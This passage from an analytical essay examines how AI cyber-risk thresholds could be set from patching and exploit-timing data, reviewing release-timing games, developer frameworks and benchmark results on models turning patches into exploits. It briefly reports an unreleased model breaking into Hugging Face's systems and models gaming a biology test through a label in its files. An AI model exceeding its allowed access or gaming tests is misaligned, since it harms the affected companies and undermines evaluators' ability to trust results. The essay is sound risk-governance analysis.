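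The same study scores each software vendor by the area between its patching curve and its exploitation curve. Scores range from −0.13 to 0.53, with Google and Microsoft highest. Patching speed explains most of the differences. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, compared with about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Because both curves show percentages, the score compares only timing, and a product that suffered ten attacks could score the same as one that suffered a million.

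### The Oracle's Gambit

In all these calculations, the exploit date is an input. In practice, it depends partly on who has access to which AI model, and defenders can use AI too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of a new AI model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer can give the defender the model a chosen number of weeks before the attacker, release it to both at once, or withhold it from both.

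The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws that neither has found yet, for 48 weeks. Each takes one action a week:

- The defender finds the flaw, writes a patch, tests it and releases it. Each step except the release can fail and need another week.
- After the release, the share of systems patched rises by 11 percentage points a week and reaches 100% after nine weeks.
- The attacker finds the flaw and writes an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can instead work backwards from it.
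- With an exploit ready, the attacker can strike every week, and the damage equals the share of systems still unpatched.

The damage from a single flaw is therefore the area under the patching curve after the exploit date, summed week by week. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best action in every situation. They then compare the results for every possible head start, subtracting a penalty for each week the developer holds the model back.

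The chance of success at each step depends on the AI model. These are the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor in the study, Mythos Preview:

| Step | Opus 4.6, chance per week | Mythos Preview, chance per week |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Derive an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

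A step with a 25% chance of being completed each week takes four weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker takes an average of $1/0.31+1/0.26\approx 7.1$ weeks to develop an exploit. The defender takes an average of $1/0.31+1/0.31+1/0.37\approx 9.2$ weeks to produce a tested patch, plus one more week to release it. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 takes an average of 11.7 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview would usually finish first.

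Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in AI capability between attacker and defender matters more than the level they share. They measure the defender's loss in units equal to the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5.

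In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best head start for defenders using Mythos Preview is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start reduces the defender's loss by 3.5 units compared with immediate public release, while the developer loses 1.2 units by waiting. Nobody measured the developer's loss. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 units a week, within the range where a limited head start beats both immediate release and no release. A higher weekly loss would shorten the best head start. They present the result as support for giving defenders early access, not as a precise duration.

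### How well do its assumptions hold?

The patching curve in Landolt and colleagues' model is too optimistic. They took Edgescan's average of 63 days to fix a flaw in the software sector and assumed that every system would be patched by then. If patching proceeds at a steady pace, finishing on day 63 gives an average of only about 32 days. An average of 63 days means finishing on day 126, so the weekly rate should be about half as high.

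Real patching also takes longer to finish than the game assumes. In Qualys's data, about 27% of instances were still open 63 days after CISA's listing, by which time every system in the game is patched. Over 48 weeks, the measured curve leaves the average system exposed for about 67 days, twice as long as the game's curve. It's unclear how this would change the best head start, because slower patching is a reason to start earlier, but no head start protects systems that never get the patch. Solving the game again with a measured curve would show which effect is larger.

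The estimates of AI ability are weaker still. They come from five "experts", all of them GPT-5.1 given different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The model converted benchmark results and other documents into weekly chances of success. One of its sources on exploit speed was the Zero Day Clock, which exaggerates how fast attackers have become.

Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random to test the effect of uncertainty, and some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases. However, they based the amount of variation on how much the five roles' estimates differed. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how well AI writes exploits, all five sets of estimates could share that error and still be close together.

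Measured times suggest that the estimates may be far off. A 29% chance per week means that Mythos Preview would take 24 days on average to derive an exploit from a patch. In the Firefox test, it exploited 8 of 18 flaws within about 12 hours and failed on the rest. The game's weekly steps can't represent an exploit that takes hours, and its fixed chance of success implies that a model will eventually exploit every flaw if it keeps trying. The 29% estimate has little influence on the results, though, because the attacker can also write an exploit without the patch. The results depend most on the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch.

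Landolt and colleagues argue that the attacker finishes first because the defender has more steps to complete, but by their own estimates, the defender finishes first when both sides use older models. With GPT-4o, the defender needs about 35 weeks on average and the attacker about 39. The attacker becomes faster than the defender with newer models because the estimated chance of writing an exploit grows more than sixfold, from 4% to 26%, while the chance of testing a patch only triples. A new model that improved patching more than exploitation could therefore help defenders even if everyone got it at the same time.

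It also matters that AI speeds up everything in the game except installation. If AI instead halved every interval, including the time owners take to install patches, the same share of systems would be exposed at first use and total exposure would halve, apart from the tail. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives another reason why speeding up both sides may not leave security unchanged. In its numerical example, patching becomes so fast that discovering flaws becomes the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited. It concludes more generally that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching.

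### When attackers can get a similar model elsewhere

In the game, the attacker has only the older model until the developer releases the new one publicly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops this assumption. Attackers might steal the new model, copy it by training on its outputs or use a competitor's. A head start then helps defenders only if their protection is in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release.

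Commey assumes that each side has a constant chance per day of getting there. If defenders deploy protection at rate $\mu$, attackers find a substitute at rate $\lambda$, and the head start lasts $\tau$ days, the chance that defenders are protected in time is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The table applies this to the head starts from *The Oracle's Gambit*, assuming defenders need 63 days on average. The first row uses Commey's baseline for attackers, about 1.05 years, and the second uses a hypothetical average of 90 days.

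| Average time for attackers to get a substitute | 12-week head start | 24-week head start |
|---|---|---|
| 384 days | 68% | 82% |
| 90 days | 53% | 58% |

Doubling the head start achieves little when substitutes arrive quickly. The 90-day case is plausible. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Project Glasswing began and scored much higher on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview originally had, although its safeguards may keep many attackers from using its exploit capability.

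If attackers find substitutes for a restricted model faster than ordinary defenders do, Commey points out, a long head start would delay defenders more than attackers. Releasing the model could still be worse overall, because it also helps less skilled attackers who had no other way to get such a model. Each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some assumptions, and the ranking depends strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

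### Risk models that start from benchmark scores

Other researchers try to estimate harm from a model's test scores. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

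They first estimated the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The next step was to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. Nine human experts made these estimates for one kind of attack, and language models acting as experts made them for the others. In seven of the nine cases, the AI models available at the time increased the expected damage.

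The human and AI estimates were close for chances of success but differed for quantities such as the number of attackers, which the AI estimators often put lower. The AI estimators also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about more capable models. This is another reason to doubt the narrow ranges in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and hope that publishing them will show where experts disagree.

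For attacks that begin with a known flaw, patch data would fit best into the chance of success. On the fitted curve, 96% of systems are unpatched at day 1 and 33% at day 30. If AI moves the exploit from day 30 to day 1 and nothing else changes, a randomly chosen target is 2.9 times as likely to be vulnerable, and expected damage rises by the same factor. Moving the exploit from day 1 to hour 1 raises expected damage by only another 4%. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish these cases unless it is reported with exploit times.

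These models risk counting patching twice, because experts who estimate the overall chance of success may already have allowed for many targets having patched. It would be safer to ask them only about the steps that patching doesn't affect, such as avoiding detection, and take the share of unpatched systems from data. Faster exploits could also lead attackers to make more attempts, but that effect belongs in a separate factor and is much harder to measure.

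*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows connect uncertain quantities and the probability of each quantity depends on those pointing to it. These networks can combine test results, incident reports and expert judgement, and users can update one part when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues want to replace thresholds based only on capability, which they consider poorly connected to evidence about real attacks.

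Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. Patching has little to do with most phishing, so using patch data would require a separate network for attacks that exploit known flaws. In a simple version, the AI model's ability would determine the date of the exploit. That date and the patching curve would determine whether a target is still vulnerable, which would affect whether the attacker gets in.

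Suppose attackers without AI have an exploit on day 30, when 33% of targets are vulnerable. A model that exploits 44% of flaws on day 1 raises the average chance that a target is vulnerable when the attack starts to

$$0.44\times 0.96+0.56\times 0.33\approx 0.61$$

A model that has the same 44% success rate but takes 60 days adds nothing, because attackers already have their own exploits by then. The network could also include the probability that attackers use a given flaw, so that not every laboratory success counts as an attack. Most of its inputs would have to come from timed tests and from patching curves for particular products.

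## What developers' cyber thresholds say now

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published cyber thresholds by January 2026. None of the main definitions gives a number of hours or days, and only one of Meta's mentions timing. The others depend on whom a model helps, how much of an attack it automates, whether it finds new flaws and how well protected its targets are. Under most of these definitions, a model that builds an exploit in 12 hours counts the same as one that needs 60 days.

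The table sorts the thresholds by what they measure. Its wording comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six developers belong. Some entries are examples or alternatives in the original, so a model need not meet all the entries in a row.

| Threshold | Attackers it helps | What it automates | Flaws it finds | Well-defended targets |
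|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Developing and using exploits | New, high-value flaws | |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Any | Sophisticated destructive attacks | Zero-days | |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Any | | | |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | | Whole attack | | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | | Finding and exploiting flaws | Zero-days | Yes |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | | Zero-days | |
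| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or experts | | Major flaws | Yes, for experts |
| OpenAI, High | | Whole attack, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Operationally relevant" flaws | Yes, for whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | | Whole attack, or finding and exploiting flaws | Zero-days | Yes |

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of the frameworks share two concerns: that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out a whole attack without human help. In explaining the first, the Forum mentions the time an attack takes, along with expertise and resources, but the developers' definitions don't include time.

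The thresholds also have little to do with patching delays. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, whereas patching data describe what happens once a fix exists. Meta's Cyber 1 gives a fully patched company network as its example of a target, which seems to exclude the unpatched machines that n-day exploits work on. The PaperCut attacker breached at least 395 organisations through software that already had a patch, and that campaign probably wouldn't count under Cyber 1. It might count under OpenAI's High threshold, if working out a flaw from its patch qualifies as discovering it.

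One reason to test models on well-defended targets is that existing tools can often break into a neglected server with a known flaw, so success there may show little about what the model adds. This reasoning doesn't hold in the first days after a patch, before any exploit is public.

The focus on unskilled attackers leaves a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled groups might use AI, although Microsoft's Critical level does. These groups can already write exploits, so a model would mainly help them write more of them faster. The Forum also leaves open whether developers should assess how much a model helps a single attacker or its combined effect on many novices. Even if a model made each novice only slightly more dangerous, together they could launch far more attacks than defenders can handle.

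### Changes during 2026

The Forum's list is already out of date for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, and none covers cyber offence. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has tiers for judging how capable a model is. When Anthropic released the framework, it said it was doing so to meet a legal requirement for developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

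The July policy also weakens the link between a threshold and an obligation. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that a careful developer who pauses while others continue could leave the world less safe.

OpenAI's thresholds have firmer consequences. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In August, OpenAI was rewriting this framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).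 OpenAI still used the existing Critical definition to assess Astra in September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence.

OpenAI has also described the High threshold in two ways that don't quite match. The framework's definition covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. In a post about its preparations for stronger models, OpenAI said High meant either building working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully helping with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that could automatically find and exploit flaws in poorly defended systems might meet the framework's definition but not the post's.

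### Meta's race against defenders

Meta's Cyber 2 threshold covers automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". The Frontier Model Forum classes it as an outcome threshold, meaning that it describes a harmful event rather than a skill. Outcome thresholds connect directly to harm, but the Forum warns that realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

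Who wins this race depends heavily on when defenders start. In a test by OpenAI, Astra took 41 hours to find new flaws in a browser and build an exploit that worked on the official release. In the records that Jibunoh and colleagues collected, vendors took a median of about nine days to fix a zero-day. If defenders start looking for flaws only when the attacker does, the exploit will usually be ready before the fix, even if defenders find the flaw immediately. The timing clause would then add almost nothing, because nearly any model that can exploit zero-days within a few days would meet it.

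The clause matters much more if defenders have already spent months searching with a similar model. Many of the flaws will be gone, and the attacker's model has to find ones the defenders missed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last.

The meaning of "patch" also matters. Defenders have a chance of patching in time if it means that the vendor has released a fix, but they almost never will if it means that every owner has installed the fix, because many machines are still unpatched a year later.

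The Frontier Model Forum lists Cybench and CyberSecEval 4 among the benchmarks Meta has cited, but a success rate on such tests can't show whether attackers would exploit a flaw before defenders patched it. A more direct test would ask the model to build an exploit for the latest, fully patched release of widely used software. Success would mean that defenders had not yet fixed the flaw for users. OpenAI's browser test came close to this, although OpenAI ran it to assess its own threshold rather than Meta's.

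Such a test still wouldn't show how far ahead of the fix the attacker was. The vendor might have been about to release it, or might have needed another three months. Developers could find out by recording when they report each flaw, whether someone else had already reported it, and when the fix comes out. They already contact the vendors, so this would take little extra work.

A threshold like Meta's can also move while the model stays the same. An older model could cross it a year after release if a flood of reports slows vendors down, then drop back below it if defenders get better tools. This makes sense for a measure of risk, but it means testing a model once before release isn't enough.

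### How developers test for a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds of test that developers use, along with their faults. Capture-the-flag exercises are self-contained hacking puzzles, and models may have seen the solutions in training. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-stage attack. They are more realistic than the puzzles, but nobody is defending the network. Benchmarks make models easy to compare until the models score so highly that the results no longer separate them. Security experts can also probe a model by hand, which may reveal abilities that a standard test misses.

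Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, because they compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as search engines. Such trials are rare. The Forum's list of public cyber evaluations, which it doesn't present as complete, has more than 40 entries, and only two, both by Meta in 2024, include one. So although many thresholds refer to how much a model helps people, most of the tests measure what the model can do by itself.

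According to the Forum, no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it remains unclear which combination of evidence would. Developers therefore base their judgement on several kinds of results.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

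A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI assessed Astra with four public benchmarks, two internal ones, tests by its own experts and tests by the outside evaluator Irregular.

One internal benchmark had 22 targets similar to software that OpenAI uses, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into 10, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. In the expert-led tests, Astra could run up to 64 subagents, and the experts supervised it without offering ideas or steering its research. It built its first browser exploit in 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the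 exploit to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

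OpenAI and Irregular probably meant different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum had already warned that developers lack an agreed standard for a well-defended system. "Many" is just as vague, since OpenAI's experts described successes on one browser and one operating system. The Critical rating is still reasonable given the evidence as a whole, because Astra found zero-days in several kinds of widely used software. But it is hard to say what slightly weaker result would have kept Astra below the threshold.

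OpenAI reported the hours, but they played no formal part in the decision, which would have been the same under its definition if each exploit had taken 12 weeks. The browser and operating system results also can't be placed on a patching curve, because the flaws were new and had no patch yet.

### "Significant" has no number

The thresholds use words such as "material" (Amazon), "meaningful" (Microsoft) and "sufficient" (Google DeepMind) to describe how much help is too much. If 10 of 100 novices complete an attack using a search engine and 20 of 100 do so with an AI model, the model has doubled the success rate, but 80% still fail. Two developers could disagree about whether this increase is significant without either breaking its own rules.

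The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts much of this criticism. It says the ambiguity leaves developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable, which makes it hard to compare standards between companies. It proposes that developers agree on what "significant" means.

Anthropic argues for leaving room for judgement because AI is developing so fast that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, based on the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

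Three recent tests support its point about fixed scores, because a threshold tied permanently to a score on any of them would soon have become useless. OpenAI retired two of them, the cyber tests it had used to identify High models, because newer models scored too well. It also retired the third, a biology test in which models had to pick out proteins that bind to a target. The models weren't supposed to know how many correct answers there were, but some worked it out from a label in the test files containing "single_true".

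This is a good argument against fixing the test in advance, but a weaker one against fixing the quantity it should measure. Anthropic fixes the quantity in its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross that threshold if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one. The new rate must be twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase.

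Applying that threshold still takes judgement, especially about what caused any increase in the rate. But outsiders can at least argue about whether the rate has doubled, and Anthropic can change its tests without changing the threshold. A cyber threshold could use the time from patch to exploit in a similar way.

OpenAI has also used numbers as a guide in biology, setting an indicative threshold of 30% correct on the protein test. It based this figure on a survey of 20 independent experts and the views of its own specialists. The figure was a judgement, but OpenAI had to commit to it before seeing a new model's score. The cyber assessment in the same document has no comparable figure.

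### The cost of each stage

Google DeepMind has proposed another way to measure uplift, by estimating how far AI reduces the time, skill or money needed for each stage of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) among public evaluations. The Forum recommends a similar method, the bottleneck assessment, which tests whether a model can do the steps that usually hold attackers back, and whether it does them significantly better than existing tools.

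Suppose a hypothetical attack takes 30 days without AI: 2 to find targets, 20 to build the exploit and 8 to break in and take control. A model that finds targets instantly would save only 2 days (7%), while one that builds the exploit in a day would save 19 (63%). After that, breaking in and taking control would be the main obstacle, and cutting exploit-building from a day to an hour would shorten the remaining 11 days by only 9%. An exploit-building benchmark score would keep rising without showing that the main obstacle was now breaking in.

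This method uses evidence from real attacks to estimate how much effort each stage normally takes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use Mandiant's M-Trends reports, among other sources, to learn how attackers work. So the data behind Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures can already help developers choose what to test.

However, costs can only partly substitute for timing. OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated Astra's cost per solved challenge at about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. An attacker could use that saving to attack more organisations, or to run more agents at once and strike sooner. Extra attacks and earlier attacks do the most harm to different organisations, so a cost estimate would need to be combined with a patching curve.

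## Setting a threshold from patching data

A threshold based on patching data would compare how quickly a model turns new patches into exploits with how quickly system owners install those patches. The table gives four hypothetical designs with example numbers. Parts of some designs have precedents in published frameworks.

| Design | What developers measure | Example of a trigger | What it misses |
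|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Time from a fix becoming public to a working exploit | Any exploit within three days | How many systems are still unpatched, and how many flaws the model can exploit |
| Patching percentile | Exploit times, and the day by which a named sector has patched a given share of its systems | Half of the exploits come before the sector has patched half of its systems | Other sectors, and how fast attackers already were |
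| Added exposure | Exploit times with and without the model, and the whole patching curve | More than 5 extra days of exposure per system, averaged over the patches tested | Whether attackers use the exploits, and how much damage they do |
| Share of patches at a given cost | Share of a month's patches that the model exploits, and cost per exploit including failures | At least 10% of patches, for under $2,000 per exploit | How long each exploit takes |

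A fixed interval is the easiest design to test. A three-day threshold would match the shortest deadline in CISA's June directive, so a model that crossed it could give attackers an exploit before even the most urgent federal patches were due. Jackson and colleagues found two partial precedents. Meta's scenario for its Cyber 2 threshold involves flaws that human expert teams would need a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this measure. But a fixed three-day interval could be too late for a browser that updates itself and needlessly strict for flaws that attackers would have exploited that quickly anyway.

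Setting the limit at a percentile of patching times avoids an arbitrary number of days. In Qualys's 2025 data, organisations had closed half of all instances about 18 days after CISA's listing, so a limit at the 50th percentile would be about 18 days. It would change as patching sped up or slowed down.

Added exposure, the area under the patching curve between the exploit dates with and without AI, comes closest to measuring harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose basing cyber thresholds on expected harm, which they calculate from the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each does. Added exposure could help estimate the chance of success, but a threshold based on it needs the most data, including how long attackers would take without the model.

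Jackson and colleagues also found a precedent for using cost. The AI company Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. Cost can change quickly even if ability doesn't. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A price cut could push an existing model over a cost-based threshold, so developers would need to check models again after release.

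### Applying one rule to real results

Under one possible rule, a model crosses the threshold if it builds exploits for at least 10% of a set of patches before owners have updated half of the affected systems. The tests by Xiao and colleagues provide enough data to apply this rule.

Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release Firefox fixes after they became public, so users could not have installed most of them before day 19. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 18 flaws (44%) in about 12 hours and clearly crosses the threshold. Opus 4.8 exploited 2 (11%) and also crosses it, because its token budget would have run out long before day 19.

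Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws (38%) before any device on Microsoft's Autopatch service would have received the update, so it crosses the threshold again. Opus 4.8 exploited none and does not cross it.

So Opus 4.8 is over the limit on the Firefox flaws and under it on the Windows flaws, but this is weak evidence that it is better at exploiting Firefox. If its two exploits had been equally likely to fall on any of the 39 flaws, there would have been a 21% chance of both being in Firefox. With one fewer exploit, it would have scored 6% on Firefox, below the limit. Its combined score on the two sets is 2 of 39, or 5%, which is also below the limit. Opus 4.8 came close to a full Windows exploit in several attempts, but the rule does not count these.

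The size of the test also affects the result because the number of exploits has to be a whole number. To reach 10%, a model needs to exploit 2 of 18 flaws, but 3 of 21. The table shows how often a model would cross the threshold if it had a given chance of exploiting each flaw, independently of the others.

| Flaws tested | Exploits needed | Crosses if true rate is 5% | Crosses if true rate is 10% | Crosses if true rate is 20% |
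|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 23% | 55% | 90% |
| 21 | 3 | 8% | 35% | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% | Over 99% |

In a test with 18 flaws, almost a quarter of models at half the limit would cross it by luck. A test with 100 flaws reliably separates models at 5% from models at 20%, though a model very close to the limit could still fall on either side. There are enough flaws for a larger test, since Microsoft alone was disclosing nearly 600 a month by the summer of 2026. At the average cost of the Windows test, testing a model on 100 flaws would cost about $85,000.

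A larger test would still mislead if the flaws tested were unrepresentative. Xiao and colleagues chose their flaws partly for practical reasons. The Firefox flaws all come from one component, and using them let the researchers build on their earlier work with Mozilla. The Windows set contains only flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control, because a program can easily check for that. So 44% and 38% are not the shares of flaws patched in a typical month that Mythos Preview could exploit.

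*CyberBinGym* instead chose 100 of 604 usable tasks so that 80% were of medium or high complexity and rare kinds of flaw appeared more often than in real life. GPT-5.6 exploited 20% of them in a few hours each, which would cross the limit. But after the researchers rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with standard protections on, the model exploited only two, or 2% of the original set. A developer could therefore put the same model on either side of the limit by choosing the test. To prevent this, developers could commit in advance to testing models on a random sample of all the security patches that certain vendors release in a month, with the default protections on.

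Counting patches may also be the wrong approach, because an attacker needs only one working exploit for a given version of a program. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about as much in total on Chrome as on Firefox.

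A model could exploit every release and still stay under a 10% limit on the share of fixes it exploits. If a release contains 18 security fixes and the model has a 5% chance of exploiting each one, it has about a 60% chance of exploiting at least one. For software that updates as a single package, measuring the share of releases the model can exploit would make more sense. The Firefox result may overstate how much patches alone help an attacker, because the attacks on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

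### Choosing the dates, sector and baseline

Exploit time and patching time need to be measured from the same day. If both were measured from the release of Firefox 148, Mythos Preview's first exploit would have come 18 days before the starting point. If both are measured from when the fix became public, the exploit came after about one hour, and the patching time includes those 18 days. It is better to start when the fix becomes public, because a model that works from patches becomes useful as soon as outsiders can read the fix. For Windows, this is the day Microsoft releases the patch. Leaks can give attackers an earlier start, but they can't be dated reliably.

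The chosen date should stay the same. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy give each of their measures one start and one end, because if a measure's start changed without notice, its values couldn't be compared.

Developers also have to decide which exploit time to use. The fastest time depends heavily on luck and tends to fall as developers test more flaws. The median doesn't exist if the model exploits fewer than half of the flaws, as it did in both of Mythos Preview's tests. The time by which the model has exploited 10% of the flaws is a reasonable compromise, since attackers can concentrate on the easiest ones. For Mythos Preview on Firefox, that is the time of its second exploit, between one and 12 hours.

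The choice of sector can determine whether a slower model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model takes 60 days to exploit 10% of patches. It would cross the threshold if the limit were 174 days, Bitsight's median for all organisations, but not if it were 45 days, the median for capital markets firms. If the limit came from a very slow sector, almost any model that can build exploits would cross, and the rule would become an ordinary capability test. Choosing a higher percentile also lengthens the limit. Organisations in Qualys's data took almost a year to close 90% of instances, so a rule that used 90% instead of half would set the limit at nearly a year.

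A speed limit should probably be based on a group that takes weeks to patch, because very slow organisations would mostly be unpatched anyway. The rule should also name the product, since the same sector can patch one firewall in days and another in months. Developers could also publish results for a slower group, so that the assessment still covers hospitals and local governments.

### Compared with what?

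A model can cross a patching percentile without helping attackers much if people could already exploit the same patches in time. The baseline for comparison might be people without any AI, or people using the best tools already available, including older AI models. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold uses attackers without generative AI as its baseline, while OpenAI's definitions don't specify one.

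*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that where AI worsens an existing risk, thresholds should usually refer to the increase and should state it in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. For patching, this means counting the added days of exposure instead of how many times faster a model makes exploit development. A model that cuts the time to develop an exploit from ten hours to one makes the work ten times faster but adds only nine hours of exposure.

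The baseline without AI is very uncertain. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites British authorities who wrote in 2023 that an exploit was usually widely available on criminal forums within a week of the patch. In the Mandiant analysis that Xiao and colleagues use, most of the flaws took a month or more to exploit.

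These differences could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model exploits 44% of flaws, each after 12 hours. If attackers would otherwise have had the exploits on day 30, the model adds an average of 7.7 days of exposure per system for each flaw tested, based on the fitted curve for 2025 patching. If they would have had them on day 7, it adds only 2.5 days. The same model would therefore cross a limit of 5 days in the first case but not in the second. The most useful experiment for this design would be to time human experts on the same patches.

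The next choice is whether to update the baseline as new models come out. Suppose each of five successive models adds 4 days of exposure over the one before. None of them crosses a 5-day limit if the baseline is always the previous model, but together they add 20 days. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows without anyone detecting it. If the baseline stays fixed at the level before the first model, the second model crosses the limit because the total increase has reached 8 days.

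However, once one dangerous model is widely available, every similar model will cross a fixed baseline, even if withholding it would protect nobody. Developers could use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and the updated one to help judge whether restricting access to it would achieve anything. The updated baseline should include only models that attackers can already get. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also counted models they expect from competitors, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

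Finally, the rule should specify the attacker's budget. GLM 5.3's attacks cost about $1,000 per Firefox version, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary testing and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. An attacker who only wants to break into Firefox might need less preparation, or could reuse someone else's. A threshold for attacks by small criminal groups could allow $2,000 per exploit and exclude elaborate preparation, while one for attacks by governments could allow far more money and preparation.

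### What a crossing should lead to

The response should depend on how the developer plans to release the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for the release method. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which users can download and modify. If restricting access cut the harm by four fifths, the 7.7 days in the example would fall to about 1.5, below the limit. But Anterola and colleagues chose these factors for illustration and acknowledge that the evidence for them is weak.

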